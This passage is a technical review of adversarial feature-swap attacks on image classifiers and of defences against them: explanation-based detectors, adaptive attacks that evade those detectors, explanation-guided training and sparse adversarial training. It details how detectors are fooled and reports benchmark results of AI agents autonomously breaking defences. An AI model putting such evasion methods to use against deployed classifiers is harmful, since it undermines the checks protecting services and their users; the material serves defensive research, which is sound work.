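Every attack fooled the classifier every time. PASA still did better than the four other detectors on the pictures from the last row (MagNet fell from 0.91 to 0.51), even though the attack targeted PASA, not the others. Bhusal and colleagues call this competitive and stress that the attack became about 400 times slower. But the attack still takes only 28 seconds on one graphics card, which isn't much of an obstacle, and an AUC of 0.69 is too low for a useful detector. More interestingly, the faked explanations overlapped with the originals by only 43%. It seems hard to keep a wrong label and a normal-looking explanation at the same time, at least with integrated gradients.

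### Pasting the suspicious region onto other pictures

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, designed a detector for patches and backdoor triggers that work on almost any picture. It takes the part of the picture that the explanation points to and tries it out elsewhere:

1. Grad-CAM finds the region that most supports the predicted label.
2. The program runs the classifier on separate segments of the picture to see which other classes might be present, and removes the areas that support those classes from the region.
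3. It pastes the remaining region onto 100 clean pictures and counts how many take on the suspicious label.
4. It repeats the pasting with random noise in place of the region's contents, and records how confident the classifier is.

The test includes noise because a large region can change a label just by covering the original object. If noise of the same shape leaves the classifier confident but the region's real contents change the label, the contents caused the change. A curve fitted to clean images then separates normal combinations of the two measurements, confidence under noise and label changes, from abnormal ones.

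| Attack | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in a face recogniser | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Flower sticker as trigger on stop signs | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| Patch on ImageNet pictures | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| Printed patch filmed next to a banana | 93.7% | 9.8% |

The last two rows are more relevant here because, like an ordinary feature swap, they involve a clean classifier. Chou and colleagues also optimised patches to fool the classifier without showing up on the Grad-CAM map. The patches did both in at most about 10% of the attacked pictures, because making a patch less visible on the map also made it less effective at fooling the classifier.

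SentiNet's test is close to what is needed to detect feature swapping, because it checks whether a region of a picture brings a label with it. If an attacker replaced a cat's face with a dog's, pasting the dog's face into the 100 test pictures would probably make the classifier label many of them "dog", while noise of the same shape would not. It is less certain that SentiNet would flag the face as abnormal, because it compares the region with regions from clean pictures, and a clean close-up of a dog contains much the same face. However, XSub picks a donor picture because it has an unusually influential pixel, so an attack that chose regions by a similar rule might stand out.

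SentiNet would probably miss the baseball that made the classifier label a grey whale as a great white shark. The "shark" label came from the combination of baseball and whale. Pasted onto a picture of a sofa or a bicycle, the ball might produce "baseball" or have no effect, but there is no reason for it to produce "shark", and SentiNet only counts pictures that take on the suspicious label.

XSub's pixel swaps are an even worse fit. Grad-CAM's map is coarse, so the region around one swapped pixel would consist almost entirely of the original cat. Pasted onto another picture, that region is more likely to push the classifier towards "cat" than "truck". With ninety swapped pixels, the region would contain more of the donor, but in the wrong arrangement and mixed with what remains of the cat. Chou and colleagues list attacks made for one particular picture, attacks in several separate places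 and very large patches as difficult. XSub's attacks are made for one particular picture and often change several separate places. When a patch covered more than about 35% of the picture, Chou and colleagues found that an attacker could avoid detection by making it partly transparent and still succeed about 90% of the time.

### Honest pictures that depend on one small thing

An unaltered image can produce the same attribution map and test results as one in which an attacker has inserted an object. In a photograph of a baseball in a large field, the label depends on a few hundred pixels, so the attribution map has one bright spot. Blacking out that spot removes the label, and pasting the ball onto other pictures may well transfer the label to them. A scan with one small tumour is similar, so treating these results as signs of an attack would cause false alarms on the scans that matter most.

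This probably explains many of the clean pictures that lost their label under masking, though Jha and colleagues didn't examine the cause. For the stop signs, Chou and colleagues blamed coarse maps that included unrelated parts of the sign. Separate thresholds for each class might help, since the label for a golf ball always depends on a small area and the label for a landscape seldom does. But those thresholds would also show an attacker which classes make the best donors.

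It would be more useful to cover the suspicious region with SentiNet's mask and have the classifier label the rest of the picture. If covering the ball leaves only an empty field, the classifier has no confident label, but if the ball was pasted beside a whale, it should still recognize the whale. This wouldn't work if the swap had overwritten the whale's own important features.

### When the attacker changes the explanation

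These checks all rely on the explanation to some degree, and an attacker can change the explanation without changing the label, as eXIAA does. The classifier's answer is then correct, but the spread of the scores or their response to noise may look abnormal. A service that rejects flagged pictures would discard correct predictions, which may be the attacker's only goal.

The reverse is more dangerous because if an attacker can move the bright area of the map from the swapped pixels to the background, the masking program blacks out some background, the label stays the same, and the picture passes as clean. SentiNet would cut out and paste the same harmless background. According to Bhusal and colleagues, attacks in earlier studies imitated clean explanations for plain gradients and two related methods, but had less success with integrated gradients.

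Chou and colleagues found that faint noise across a whole image could reproduce a Grad-CAM map of their choice almost exactly, while noise confined to one corner only affected the map near that corner. They set the first result aside because they assumed an attacker who controls only a sticker placed in front of a camera. An attacker who uploads an image file controls every pixel, but would still need the network's gradients, or a great many queries, to find the right noise.

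## Do detectors hold when the attacker knows about them?

Detectors usually fail when the attacker knows about them. In the main studies of this question, attackers who designed their images to evade a detector got most or nearly all of them past it. None of those attackers swapped features, and the test of XSub against Beatrix involved no attempt at evasion, so nobody knows how well a swap designed to pass a detector would work.

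### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know there is a detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector's design and weights. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the design and training method, but has to train a copy on other images, attack the copy, and hope the resulting images also fool the original.

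Their attack searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. The program minimises

(size of the change)² + c × penalty

where the penalty falls to zero once the classifier gives that label, and c sets how much the label matters compared with the size. To attack a separate detector as well, they combined it with the classifier and treated "adversarial" as one more class. Suppose the classifier's highest logit is 4.0 and the detector's raw output is D, with an alarm whenever D is positive. The extra class gets a score of (D + 1) × 4.0. If D is 0.5, that makes 6.0, and "adversarial" wins. If D is −0.5, it makes 2.0 and loses. A picture that gets the wrong label from this combined network has therefore fooled the classifier and the detector together.

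The table shows how much larger the changes had to be when a perfect-knowledge attacker also had to get past a detector. On this scale, turning one pixel of a digit from black to white counts as 1.

| Detector | Pictures | Size without detector | Size with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with an "adversarial" class | Digits | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Second network that examines the picture | Digits | 2.05 | 2.31 |
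| Second network that examines inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Density test on the last hidden layer | Digits | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout | Digits | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

The density test checks whether a picture's activity resembles that of clean pictures with the same label. It made attacks on digits harder, but it was useless on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the adversarial pictures looked more normal than their originals. Some detectors failed even when the attacker didn't know about them. The detector that examines inner layers caught 99% of simple attacks, but against the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack it caught 81% and flagged 28% of clean pictures. An early batch test, similar in purpose to USAD, detected nothing unusual in 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 pictures.

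Another detector worked on digit images because it picked up changes to the border pixels, which are almost always black and which ordinary attacks alter slightly. An attacker can leave those pixels unchanged. A detector trained on XSub's published settings could fail in the same way, by learning to recognise only impossible pixel values rather than other signs of a swap.

The dropout detector did best. It switches off random parts of the network, runs the picture 30 times, and raises an alarm if the predictions vary too much. It caught 95% of ordinary Carlini-Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10. Adding an extra class worked poorly here, and the detector still caught 60% of the pictures. Carlini and Wagner then searched for pictures that fooled many randomly thinned networks at once, which succeeded 98% of the time. Stopping after the first attempt would have made the detector look much stronger than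 it was. The changes on CIFAR-10 were about five times larger than before but still invisible, and they called dropout the only defence in the study that was "not completely broken".

Attackers often needed only limited knowledge of the detector. Against the retrained classifier, 98% of the digits altered to fool a copy also fooled the original, although the two shared no training pictures. Against dropout, the figure was 90%, or 98% with slightly larger changes.

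### Imitating a clean picture's logits

In 2019 Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann proposed a detector that adds noise to a picture and measures how the logits change. Noise tends to push an adversarial picture's logits back towards the true class, and they reported detecting 99% of attacks with 1% false positives. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, evaded the detector by recording the average logits of clean pictures in each class, with and without noise, and then altering the attacked picture until its logits matched the averages for the wrong class.

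At a 5% false positive rate and one of the better noise levels, the detector caught 99.9% of ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10. It caught 48.8% when the attacker made the attack work on noisy copies too, a countermeasure Roth and colleagues had suggested. It caught 2.2% of imitation attacks, its highest rate against them at any of the four noise levels. It therefore flagged these pictures less often than clean ones, probably because a picture built to match the class average looks more typical than most real pictures.

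Retraining didn't help for long. Hosseini and colleagues trained a new detector on the imitations, and it caught 62.7% of them but only 1.7% of attacks aimed at it. After 25 rounds of alternating attacks and retraining, the final version caught 83.1% of the original imitations and 2.9% of new attacks. PASA also relies on noise, but its performance fell less when attackers imitated clean outputs, perhaps because they had to imitate the explanation as well.

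### A detector that compares pictures with prototypes

*Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2019) reports better results. Its "bag of words" network stores prototypes, each with a generated image that shows what it stands for, and labels a picture by how well its parts match each prototype. If an attack makes the network label a cat as a truck, the best match should be a truck prototype. A second network compares that prototype's image with the submitted picture and raises an alarm if the two seem to belong to different classes.

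The first adaptive attacker knew this strategy but didn't have the detector. The detector's AUC stayed between 0.96 and 0.97 on clothing, house numbers and CIFAR-10, and Nakka and Salzmann concluded that it was still robust. But the attack was poorly designed. It tried to keep the picture's prototype matches close to the original's, which made the label harder to change because the classifier bases the label on those matches. The attack also didn't account for the comparison that triggers the alarm.

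A second attacker had access to everything and targeted the comparison directly. This attack got past the detector 100% of the time on digits and clothing. After Nakka and Salzmann retrained the detector on such attacks, the success rate fell to 8% on digits and 27.2% on clothing. They give no such result for CIFAR-10, where Carlini and Wagner found that defences that worked on digits often failed.

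The design might suit region swaps, though nobody seems to have tried it on them. In the whale-and-baseball example, the best match should be a shark prototype, and a picture of a shark doesn't look much like a whale beside a baseball.

Newer detectors that train against adaptive attacks from the start can still miss most of them. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second network to check the classifier's answers. The training used attacks that targeted both networks and changed each value by at most 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught about 39% of adaptive attacks of that kind, with roughly 5% false positives. It caught 2.7% when the limit applied to the overall size of the change instead. Attacks under this second limit are a little closer to feature swaps, because they could turn three pixels from black to white. On STL-10, the detector caught 62% of them.

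### Why near-perfect detection would be surprising

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that anyone with a detector robust to changes of size d could build a classifier robust to changes of size d/2, though the classifier might take far too long to run. A detector here is a classifier that can also refuse to answer. It is robust on a picture if it labels the clean version correctly and, for every altered version within the size limit, either gives the correct label or refuses to answer.

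The proof works for any measure of distance that obeys the usual rules, including the number of pixels that differ. Suppose a detector is robust to any change of up to 90 pixels, and an attacker alters 45 pixels of a cat picture. The classifier works like this:

1. Run the detector on the altered picture. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it raises an alarm, search all the pictures that differ from the altered one in at most 45 pixels until the detector accepts one, and return its label.

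The search always finds a picture, because the original cat picture is within 45 pixels and the detector accepts it. The label is always correct too, because any picture the search finds is at most 45 + 45 = 90 pixels from the original, and within that distance the detector either gives the correct label or raises an alarm. But for a CIFAR-10 image, the number of pictures to search has more than 400 digits.

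Good detectors may still be possible under this result, but catching nearly every 90-pixel change would be as big an advance as classifying correctly under nearly every 45-pixel change, unless unlimited computing time makes such classification much easier. Tramèr knows of no way to exploit that time and points to evidence that classifiers lack training data rather than computing time. For comparison, changing 20 freely chosen pixels cut accuracy to 8.5% or less in five networks hardened against small changes.

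Tramèr used the theorem to check the published claims for 14 detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier better than any that existed. For example, feature squeezing's ImageNet results implied 67% robust accuracy at a distance where the best classifier reached 54%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, which is the most likely reason for the inflated figures. The two that passed were the log-odds detector and Jha and colleagues' masking method. An imitation attack had already beaten the log-odds detector, so a claim can pass this check and still be wrong.

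The theorem has little to say about some swaps:

- For a one-pixel swap, half the distance is less than one pixel. A detector that caught every one-pixel change would imply only a classifier that gets clean pictures right, so the theorem gives no reason to doubt it.
- It doesn't cover pasted regions, as Tramèr points out for adversarial patches. Two small patches in opposite corners don't add up to one larger patch, and the proof needs changes to add up in that way.
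- It assumes an attacker who can choose any pixels and any colours. A detector that caught only pixels from donor images could work without implying a robust classifier.

USAD's near-perfect results on changes of up to 100 pixels don't conflict with the theorem either, since USAD evaluates batches and was tested against one particular attack.

### What an adaptive swap could change

Vu and colleagues set K, alpha and beta in advance, and XSub doesn't adjust these settings or its choice of donor in response to a detector. Beatrix's detection rates of 9% to 56% were therefore measured against an attacker who wasn't trying to evade it. No published swap is designed to do so, so the effects below are inferences from XSub's design and results.

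The obvious first step for an attacker who knows about the detectors is a plain swap, which passes the range check and which Beatrix would probably flag less often. However, a plain swap of one pixel works only about 10% of the time.

The attacker can make up for this by trying more donors. If one donor from each of the nine other classes had an independent 10.3% chance of success, at least one would work on 62% of pictures. The true figure is probably lower, because if one donor fails on a picture, others are likely to fail too. The attacker could also raise K, which helps against some detectors, such as the masking test, but hurts against others, such as Beatrix, and makes the tampering easier for people to see. A donor with colours close to the ones it replaces would be harder to spot, but would probably also be less likely to change the label.

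Running several detectors at once might close the gaps, since different settings suit different detectors, but *Adversarial Example Defenses* carries the subtitle "Ensembles of Weak Defenses Are Not Strong". Still, the attackers in that line of work usually had gradients, while an XSub attacker has to find a suitable combination of settings by trial and error.

To get past a detector by trial and error, the attacker needs to know when it has raised an alarm. A service that answers "picture rejected" always reveals this, but one that returns a label as usual and sends the picture to a reviewer doesn't. The attacker could instead build a copy of the detector, which for Beatrix takes only a network and 30 clean pictures per class. But when Carlini and Wagner tested copies of separate detectors, the attacker still had the real classifier's weights, which XSub's attacker lacks. Testing nine donors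 and five values of K by trial and error also means uploading 45 versions of the same picture, which a service that compares recent uploads might detect more easily than any single swap.

### Agents that break defences

Designing an adaptive attack used to take an expert, which gave weak defences some protection. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how far AI agents can do this work alone. It has 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a teaching course. An agent gets the code and 1,000 images, and has to write an attack that stays within a perturbation limit such as 8/255. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy under attack falls below half its clean accuracy.

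| Agent | Research code | Course exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Several agents combined | 37% | 87% |

The last two rows come from the conference version that Carlini and colleagues published in July 2025. No newer scores seem to have appeared, and agents have become much better at programming since then, so 37% is best read as a minimum. In the earlier tests, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. In *Claudini* (2026), agents went beyond applying known attacks and invented attack algorithms for language models that beat more than 30 existing ones.

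The defences that survived weren't necessarily strong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 of the 51 research implementations. In 20 of those cases it never got the defence running in a usable form, and in another nine it couldn't make the defence differentiable, so it couldn't compute gradients. No agent in the March 2025 tests broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't have.

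An agent tuning a feature swap against a live service would avoid these obstacles because it wouldn't need the defence's code or gradients. A short program could try different donors and settings and record which pictures get through. It is unknown whether this search would find many successful swaps, but setting it up would take very little skill.

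## Does training for stable or sensible explanations protect the prediction?

Instead of adding a detector, a defender can train the classifier so that its explanations are harder to disturb or point to more sensible parts of the picture. Such training often makes classifiers more robust, but most of the gain seems to come from ordinary adversarial training, which uses attacked pictures with their correct labels. Nobody seems to have tested any of these methods against feature swaps.

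Some papers describe training for stable explanations, which barely change when the picture barely changes. Others describe training for sensible explanations, which show the classifier relying on the object and not on the background. A classifier that achieves either aim, or both, can still misclassify a picture after a one-pixel swap.

### A penalty for explanations that move

In 2018 Ross and Doshi-Velez trained networks with a penalty on large gradients, which makes both the output and the explanation change more smoothly. A method called RAR followed in 2019 and used attacked pictures. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, gives its loss, the number that training tries to make small, in a general form:

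loss = CE(f(x̃), y) + λ × d(h(x), h(x̃))

Here x is the clean picture, x̃ is an attacked version and y is the correct label. CE, the cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier f gives the correct label. It is 0.11 when that probability is 90% and 2.3 when it is 10%. The explanation is written h, and d measures the distance between two explanations, such as their average squared difference. λ sets how much that distance matters.

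Training with the cross-entropy term alone is ordinary adversarial training. Only the distance term concerns explanations, so a fair test has to compare training with the full loss to adversarial training alone.

A classifier can also minimize the distance term perfectly by giving the same explanation for every picture, as Noppel points out. Noppel's own versions of the loss therefore add a penalty for departing from the original network's explanations. This keeps the explanations informative, but it doesn't make the label any safer if the original network was easy to fool.

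### A perfectly steady explanation and a wrong label

Suppose a picture has four pixels, and a linear classifier computes

score = 4p₁ + 2p₂ + p₃ + p₄ − 4

A positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "truck". The gradient is 4, 2, 1, 1 for every picture, so a gradient explanation never changes and the distance term is always zero.

If each pixel has an average brightness of 0.5, its SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its brightness and 0.5. The table gives these values for a cat picture and for a truck picture, the donor.

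| Pixel | Weight | Cat picture | SHAP value for "cat" | Truck picture | SHAP value for "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

The cat picture scores 2.0. Pixel 1 ranks highest in both pictures, so a plain swap with K = 1 changes it from 0.9 to 0.1. The score drops by 3.2 to −1.2, and the classifier labels the picture "truck". The gradient is still 4, 2, 1, 1.

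This classifier also resists small changes to pixels. An attacker who can change every pixel by 8/255 can move the score by at most 0.25, which is too little to change the prediction from "cat".

A gradient is arguably a poor explanation because it ignores the pixel values. SHAP values do react to the swap, which changes the SHAP value of pixel 1 from 1.6 to −1.6. SHAP values and integrated gradients also sum to the change in the output from a fixed baseline, so if they all stay nearly the same, the output can't move far. This is the best argument for training on stable explanations, and RAR was designed around integrated gradients. But the training only covers small changes. Changes within 8/255 move the SHAP value of pixel 1 by at most 0.13, which leaves little to penalise, while the swap moves the pixel about 25 times as far.

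### The Karlsruhe experiments

A real network can also have stable explanations but labels that an attack can change. In *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026) further trained small CIFAR-10 networks on several kinds of attack. They used Grad-CAM for the explanations and let attacks change each pixel value by at most 8/255. Some attacks were designed to change the label, some to make the explanation look like a square, and some to do both. Against the undefended networks, an attack with both goals changed every label and produced a convincing square 99.3% of the time.

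One of the defences they tried builds on TRADES, a standard form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean pictures against steady predictions under attack. They added penalties for explanations that move. The results depended on what the attacks used in training were meant to change:

| Goal of the training attacks | Clean accuracy | Accuracy when the attacker targets the label | Squares forged when the label stays the same |
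|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 78.3% | 32.8% | 0.4% |
| Explanation, keeping the label | 88.1% | 9.6% | 0.2% |
| Both | 81.4% | 36.2% | 0.0% |

The middle row resembles the linear example. Training made the explanation very hard to forge, but the label remained easy to change. When the attacker tried to do both, this network labelled only 3.0% of pictures correctly, although the attacker forged the square in just 0.1%. With a different loss, the same choice of training attacks didn't even stabilize the explanation, and attackers forged the square 99.9% of the time.

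Training to protect the prediction did also protect the explanation. Three standard forms of adversarial training, which never use an explanation, reduced the forged squares to 0% when the attacker kept the label. They also kept more than 40% of labels correct when the attacker targeted the label. The versions with explanation penalties took about six times as long per pass through the training data and usually did no better, except on clean accuracy. Hahnemann and colleagues conclude that the extra effort "yields little to no benefit right now".

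ATEX and CRC train classifiers to give stable explanations on altered images, but they don't train on real attacks. Accuracy under attacks on the label stayed below 10% with both methods. This is the clearest evidence that stable explanations alone do little to protect the prediction.

Four earlier studies, from 2019 to 2021, reported better results for combined training with integrated gradients. According to Noppel, those studies measured the robustness of the label and of the explanation on different attacked pictures. The Karlsruhe team measured both on the same pictures, but used only Grad-CAM, one small type of network and changes spread across the picture. It did not test sparse attacks or swaps.

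### Teaching the classifier where to look

Training for sensible explanations needs a mask M that marks where the classifier ought to look. Early methods, such as one called "Right for the Right Reasons", relied on experts to mark the irrelevant features. A typical penalty compares the explanation with the mask at every position:

−[m log φ + (1 − m) log(1 − φ)]

Here m is 1 on the object and 0 on the background, and φ is the strength of the explanation at that position, between 0 and 1. On the object, the penalty is 0.11 if φ is 0.9 and 2.3 if φ is 0.1. On the background, these penalties are reversed. Training adds the average penalty over all positions to the ordinary classification loss.

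Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, use this penalty without hand-drawn masks. Their method, EGAT, uses a greyscale copy of the picture as M, so a pixel's brightness determines how much attention it should get. They argue that this picks out object boundaries and other patterns that often go with the content. But if the picture shows a black cat on snow, the penalty rewards the network for relying on the snow. Masks drawn by people worked better on unfamiliar collections of photographs, raising clean accuracy on one from 46.6% to 56.8%, but Chen and colleagues report no results under attack for those masks.

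Even a perfect mask wouldn't stop a feature swap. In the linear example, let pixels 1 and 2 be the cat and pixels 3 and 4 the background, and train the classifier to ignore the background completely:

score = 4p₁ + 2p₂ − 3

The cat picture still scores 2.0, and the swap still lowers its score to −1.2, because the classifier uses only the part of the picture showing the cat, which the attacker has changed. The same would happen with a real network that recognised cats by their ears if an attacker replaced the ears with a dog's.

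EGAT's mathematical result has this limitation too. Chen and colleagues bound how far the prediction can move between two pictures that show the same object on different backgrounds. They say the result also covers adversarial images, but that is true only if the attack leaves the object unchanged. Most attacks change the object, and a feature swap targets the pixels that matter most, which in this case are all on the object.

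Oveis, Giusti and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Driven Resilient Image Classification in the Presence of Adversarial Perturbations*, use SHAP for a similar purpose, to check whether a classifier for aircraft in satellite images focuses on the aircraft or on unrelated background patterns. A donor pixel placed on the aircraft's wing should pass this check because it is on the aircraft.

### EGAT without the guidance

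EGAT combines both aims with adversarial training. It keeps the mask penalty and adds one for differences between a clean picture and its attacked version, in both the class probabilities and the Grad-CAM map. It also trains on blends of two pictures from the same class and rewards compact explanations.

Chen and colleagues report a 37% gain in accuracy under attack with 16% more training time. The 37% is probably in percentage points, because a relative gain of that size would require a competing method with about 41% accuracy, and the best one averages 24%. The 16% is very unlikely to be relative to plain training, because making attacked pictures normally takes several extra passes through the network.

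They tested a ResNet-50 on four collections of photographs and on pictures from four wildlife cameras. They also ran EGAT without the mask penalty to measure how much the guidance contributes. The table gives accuracy under projected gradient descent that can change each pixel value by at most 0.02, or about 5/255.

| Pictures | Plain training | EGAT without mask penalty | Full EGAT |
|---|---|---|---|
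| Caltech101 | 38.5% | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| LabelMe | 4.2% | 55.7% | 55.7% |
| SUN09 | 7.0% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| VOC2007 | 13.0% | 47.6% | 45.2% |
| Camera 38 | 9.8% | 54.3% | 54.5% |
| Camera 43 | 16.4% | 49.6% | 48.3% |
| Camera 46 | 3.6% | 42.8% | 42.4% |
| Camera 100 | 12.1% | 62.4% | 55.3% |
| Average | 13.1% | 58.1% | 56.5% |

The mask penalty made the network slightly less robust on average but improved the explanations. At camera 46, for example, removing the highlighted region lowered the network's confidence by 58 points, compared with 38 without the penalty. Chen and colleagues suggest leaving the guidance out when nobody needs the explanations.

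The reverse experiment kept the mask penalty and removed the adversarial part. Accuracy under attack was 36.2% at camera 38, a real improvement over plain training, but only 7.4% on SUN09 and 4.4% at camera 46.

Ordinary adversarial training may not explain the entire gain, because the version without the mask penalty still has the Grad-CAM steadiness term and the blended pictures. Chen and colleagues didn't include a network with adversarial training alone. Given the Karlsruhe results, I would guess that such a network would come close.

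EGAT also beat its competitors under three other attacks, one of which uses a diffusion model to make the changes look more natural. None of the four attacks limits the number of changed pixels or takes features from a donor image.

### Removing features that look spurious

Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, use LIME to find features that the classifier shouldn't rely on. They flag a feature if it has a high LIME score that a stronger reference network doesn't support, if the output is very sensitive to it, or if its LIME score varies a lot when the picture changes slightly. The program blanks out the flagged features in the training pictures and retrains the network with the loss

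loss = classification loss + α × adversarial loss + λ × sensitivity penalty

The adversarial loss is the classification loss on pictures attacked with the fast gradient sign method, and the sensitivity penalty is the average squared gradient of the flagged features. The program then looks for spurious features again and repeats the process.

On CIFAR-10, with changes limited to 0.01 per value, accuracy under projected gradient descent rose from 44.1% to 71.4%. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 23.1% to 42.0%. But the method includes adversarial training, and the comparison is with an undefended network. Wang and colleagues mention ablation studies in their conclusion but don't report any, so how much LIME contributed is unknown.

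One result suggests that some of the robustness is specific to the attack used in training. On foggy versions of the CIFAR-10 pictures, as the limit on the size of the changes rose from 0.01 to 0.03, accuracy stayed at about 57% under the fast gradient sign method but fell from 34% to 2% under projected gradient descent. A network that resisted small changes in general wouldn't show such a gap between the two attacks.

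Wang and colleagues also derive a minimum size for any successful attack. Their formula assumes the gradients of the flagged features are zero, but training only makes them small. An attacker who can change thousands of values could still combine many small effects, so the minimum isn't guaranteed to hold for the trained network.

Against a feature swap, the main problem is choosing which features to suppress. The cat's ears are important to both the classifier and the reference network, so LIME gives no reason to flag them. They are also the features an XSub attacker would replace. The experiments covered the two gradient attacks and ordinary image corruptions such as noise and fog, but no sparse attack.

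Some of the same researchers had tried guidance without adversarial training in 2025. *Explainability-Driven Defense*, by Wang, Uddin and colleagues, used Grad-CAM maps from a ResNet-50 to alter the training pictures of a smaller network. The three versions blacked out the less important areas, blurred them, or dimmed areas that were important only to the smaller network.

They report that blurring gave the largest improvement in accuracy under projected gradient descent, from 0% to about 10% on CIFAR-10 and to about 1% on CIFAR-100. Random guessing would give the same rates, since the datasets have 10 and 100 classes. The CIFAR-10 figure also stayed between 9% and 11% as the limit on the attack rose from 0.01 to 0.10. If the network had some real resistance, its accuracy should fall as the attack gets stronger, so it seems more likely that the network has stopped responding usefully to the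 images.

The dimming version scored 0% on CIFAR-10 at limits of 0.02 and above, the same as the undefended network. Under the fast gradient sign method, it gained at most one or two points. Without adversarial training, sensible explanations therefore added almost no protection here, although a stronger mask or network might do better. Wang and colleagues tested only these two gradient attacks, not sparse changes or swaps.

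### Relying on more of the object

The robustness these methods share with adversarial training may not help much against swaps. It comes from training on small changes across the whole picture, and such training gave other networks little protection against large changes to a few pixels.

Explanations might be more promising as a way to stop the classifier from depending on a few features. SGDrop, which Chen and colleagues compared with EGAT, hides the most important features during training so that the network has to learn from others. Under projected gradient descent it averaged 17%, only slightly better than plain training at 13%. But feature swaps exploit heavy reliance on a few pixels much more directly than projected gradient descent does, so SGDrop is worth testing against them. EGAT rewards compact explanations, which could make the network depend more on a few features.

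In the linear example, giving all four pixels a weight of 2 would halve the effect of the one-pixel swap, from 3.2 to 1.6. A cat picture with a score above 1.6 would then still be classified as a cat after the swap. The example picture would score only 1.2 with the new weights, so the swap would still change its label to truck. An attacker could overcome a higher score by swapping a second pixel.

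## Does training or certifying against few-pixel changes work better?

Training on few-pixel attacks works much better than training on faint changes across the whole picture. The best network trained this way still classifies 58% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly when an attacker can give any 20 pixels any colour, compared with 3% to 12% for nine networks trained to resist faint changes. A certificate is a proof that no change within a limit can alter a label, so it covers feature swaps within that limit without a separate test. But the best certificates typically cover about a dozen pixels on CIFAR-10, and they come with a large loss of accuracy. Nobody seems to have run XSub against any of these defences, and its 90-pixel attack is probably too large for all of them.

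### Why a swap counts as a sparse attack

A plain swap gives K pixels new colours from a real photograph. The result is a valid picture that differs from the original in at most K pixels, so a sparse attacker with a budget of K pixels could have made it too. If a classifier correctly labels every picture within that budget, it withstands the swap, whatever donor photograph or explanation method the attacker uses.

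This holds only if the pixel values are valid, so the defender still needs a range check to stop the values that XSub produces at alpha 100. The budget must also match the number of pixels that change, which can be 2K under XSub's printed formula.

Resisting only swaps is a far weaker standard than resisting any few-pixel change. A sparse attacker who changes one CIFAR-10 pixel can choose from 1,024 positions and about 16.8 million colours, which gives about 17 billion possible pictures. An XSub attacker with one donor for each of the nine other classes can make only nine. Using every training picture from those classes as a donor would raise that to at most 45,000, all with the change in the same place. With fewer options, XSub's plain one-pixel swap succeeds less often, about 10% of the time, whereas Su and colleagues' search over positions and colours changed 23% to 35% of labels, though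 on different networks.

A low score against sparse attacks therefore doesn't show that a classifier is weak against swaps.

### Training on sparse attacks

To train on sparse attacks, a defender needs one that is fast enough to run on every batch of training pictures. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, built one by writing the change to a picture as

change = p × m

where p holds an amount of change for every pixel, and the mask m is 1 for the K pixels that change and 0 for the rest. The program improves p with ordinary gradient steps. It can't move m in small steps, so it keeps a continuous score for each pixel, adjusts the scores using the gradient, and sets m to 1 for the K highest. It picks new random scores if the mask stops changing and the attack still hasn't worked.

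Training runs 20 rounds of this attack on each batch. One version, sAT, uses the attacked pictures for ordinary adversarial training. The other, sTRADES, uses the TRADES loss, which also rewards accuracy on clean pictures. Both let the attack change 120 pixels during training, far more than the tests allow, because a larger training budget makes the network more robust.

The strongest test of these networks so far is in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*. Its attack, GRS, starts with K random pixels and swaps some of them for others at each step. It uses the gradient to propose which pixels to swap and what colours to use, but keeps a swap only if it lowers the margin. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 pictures that each network still labelled correctly.

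| Changed pixels | Standard network | sAT | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.9% | 84.5% | 89.8% |
| 5 | 6.0% | 71.2% | – |
| 10 | 0.1% | 57.3% | – |
| 20 | – | 34.8% | 58.0% |
| 30 | – | 19.7% | – |

The clean accuracies come from Zhong and Liu, whose standard network has a slightly different design. The sAT figures for 5, 10 and 30 pixels come from an earlier version of GRS that does about equally well on CIFAR-10.

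sTRADES is clearly the better of the two, and it costs only about four points of clean accuracy. By Tramèr's result, a detector that did better than 58% against 40-pixel changes would imply a better 20-pixel classifier than this one, though perhaps an impractically slow one.

There are no results for 90 pixels. sAT loses about 40% of its remaining accuracy with each ten extra pixels, and if that rate held, its accuracy would be about 1% at 90 pixels. A 90-pixel swap should do less damage than a 90-pixel search, but nobody has measured how much less.

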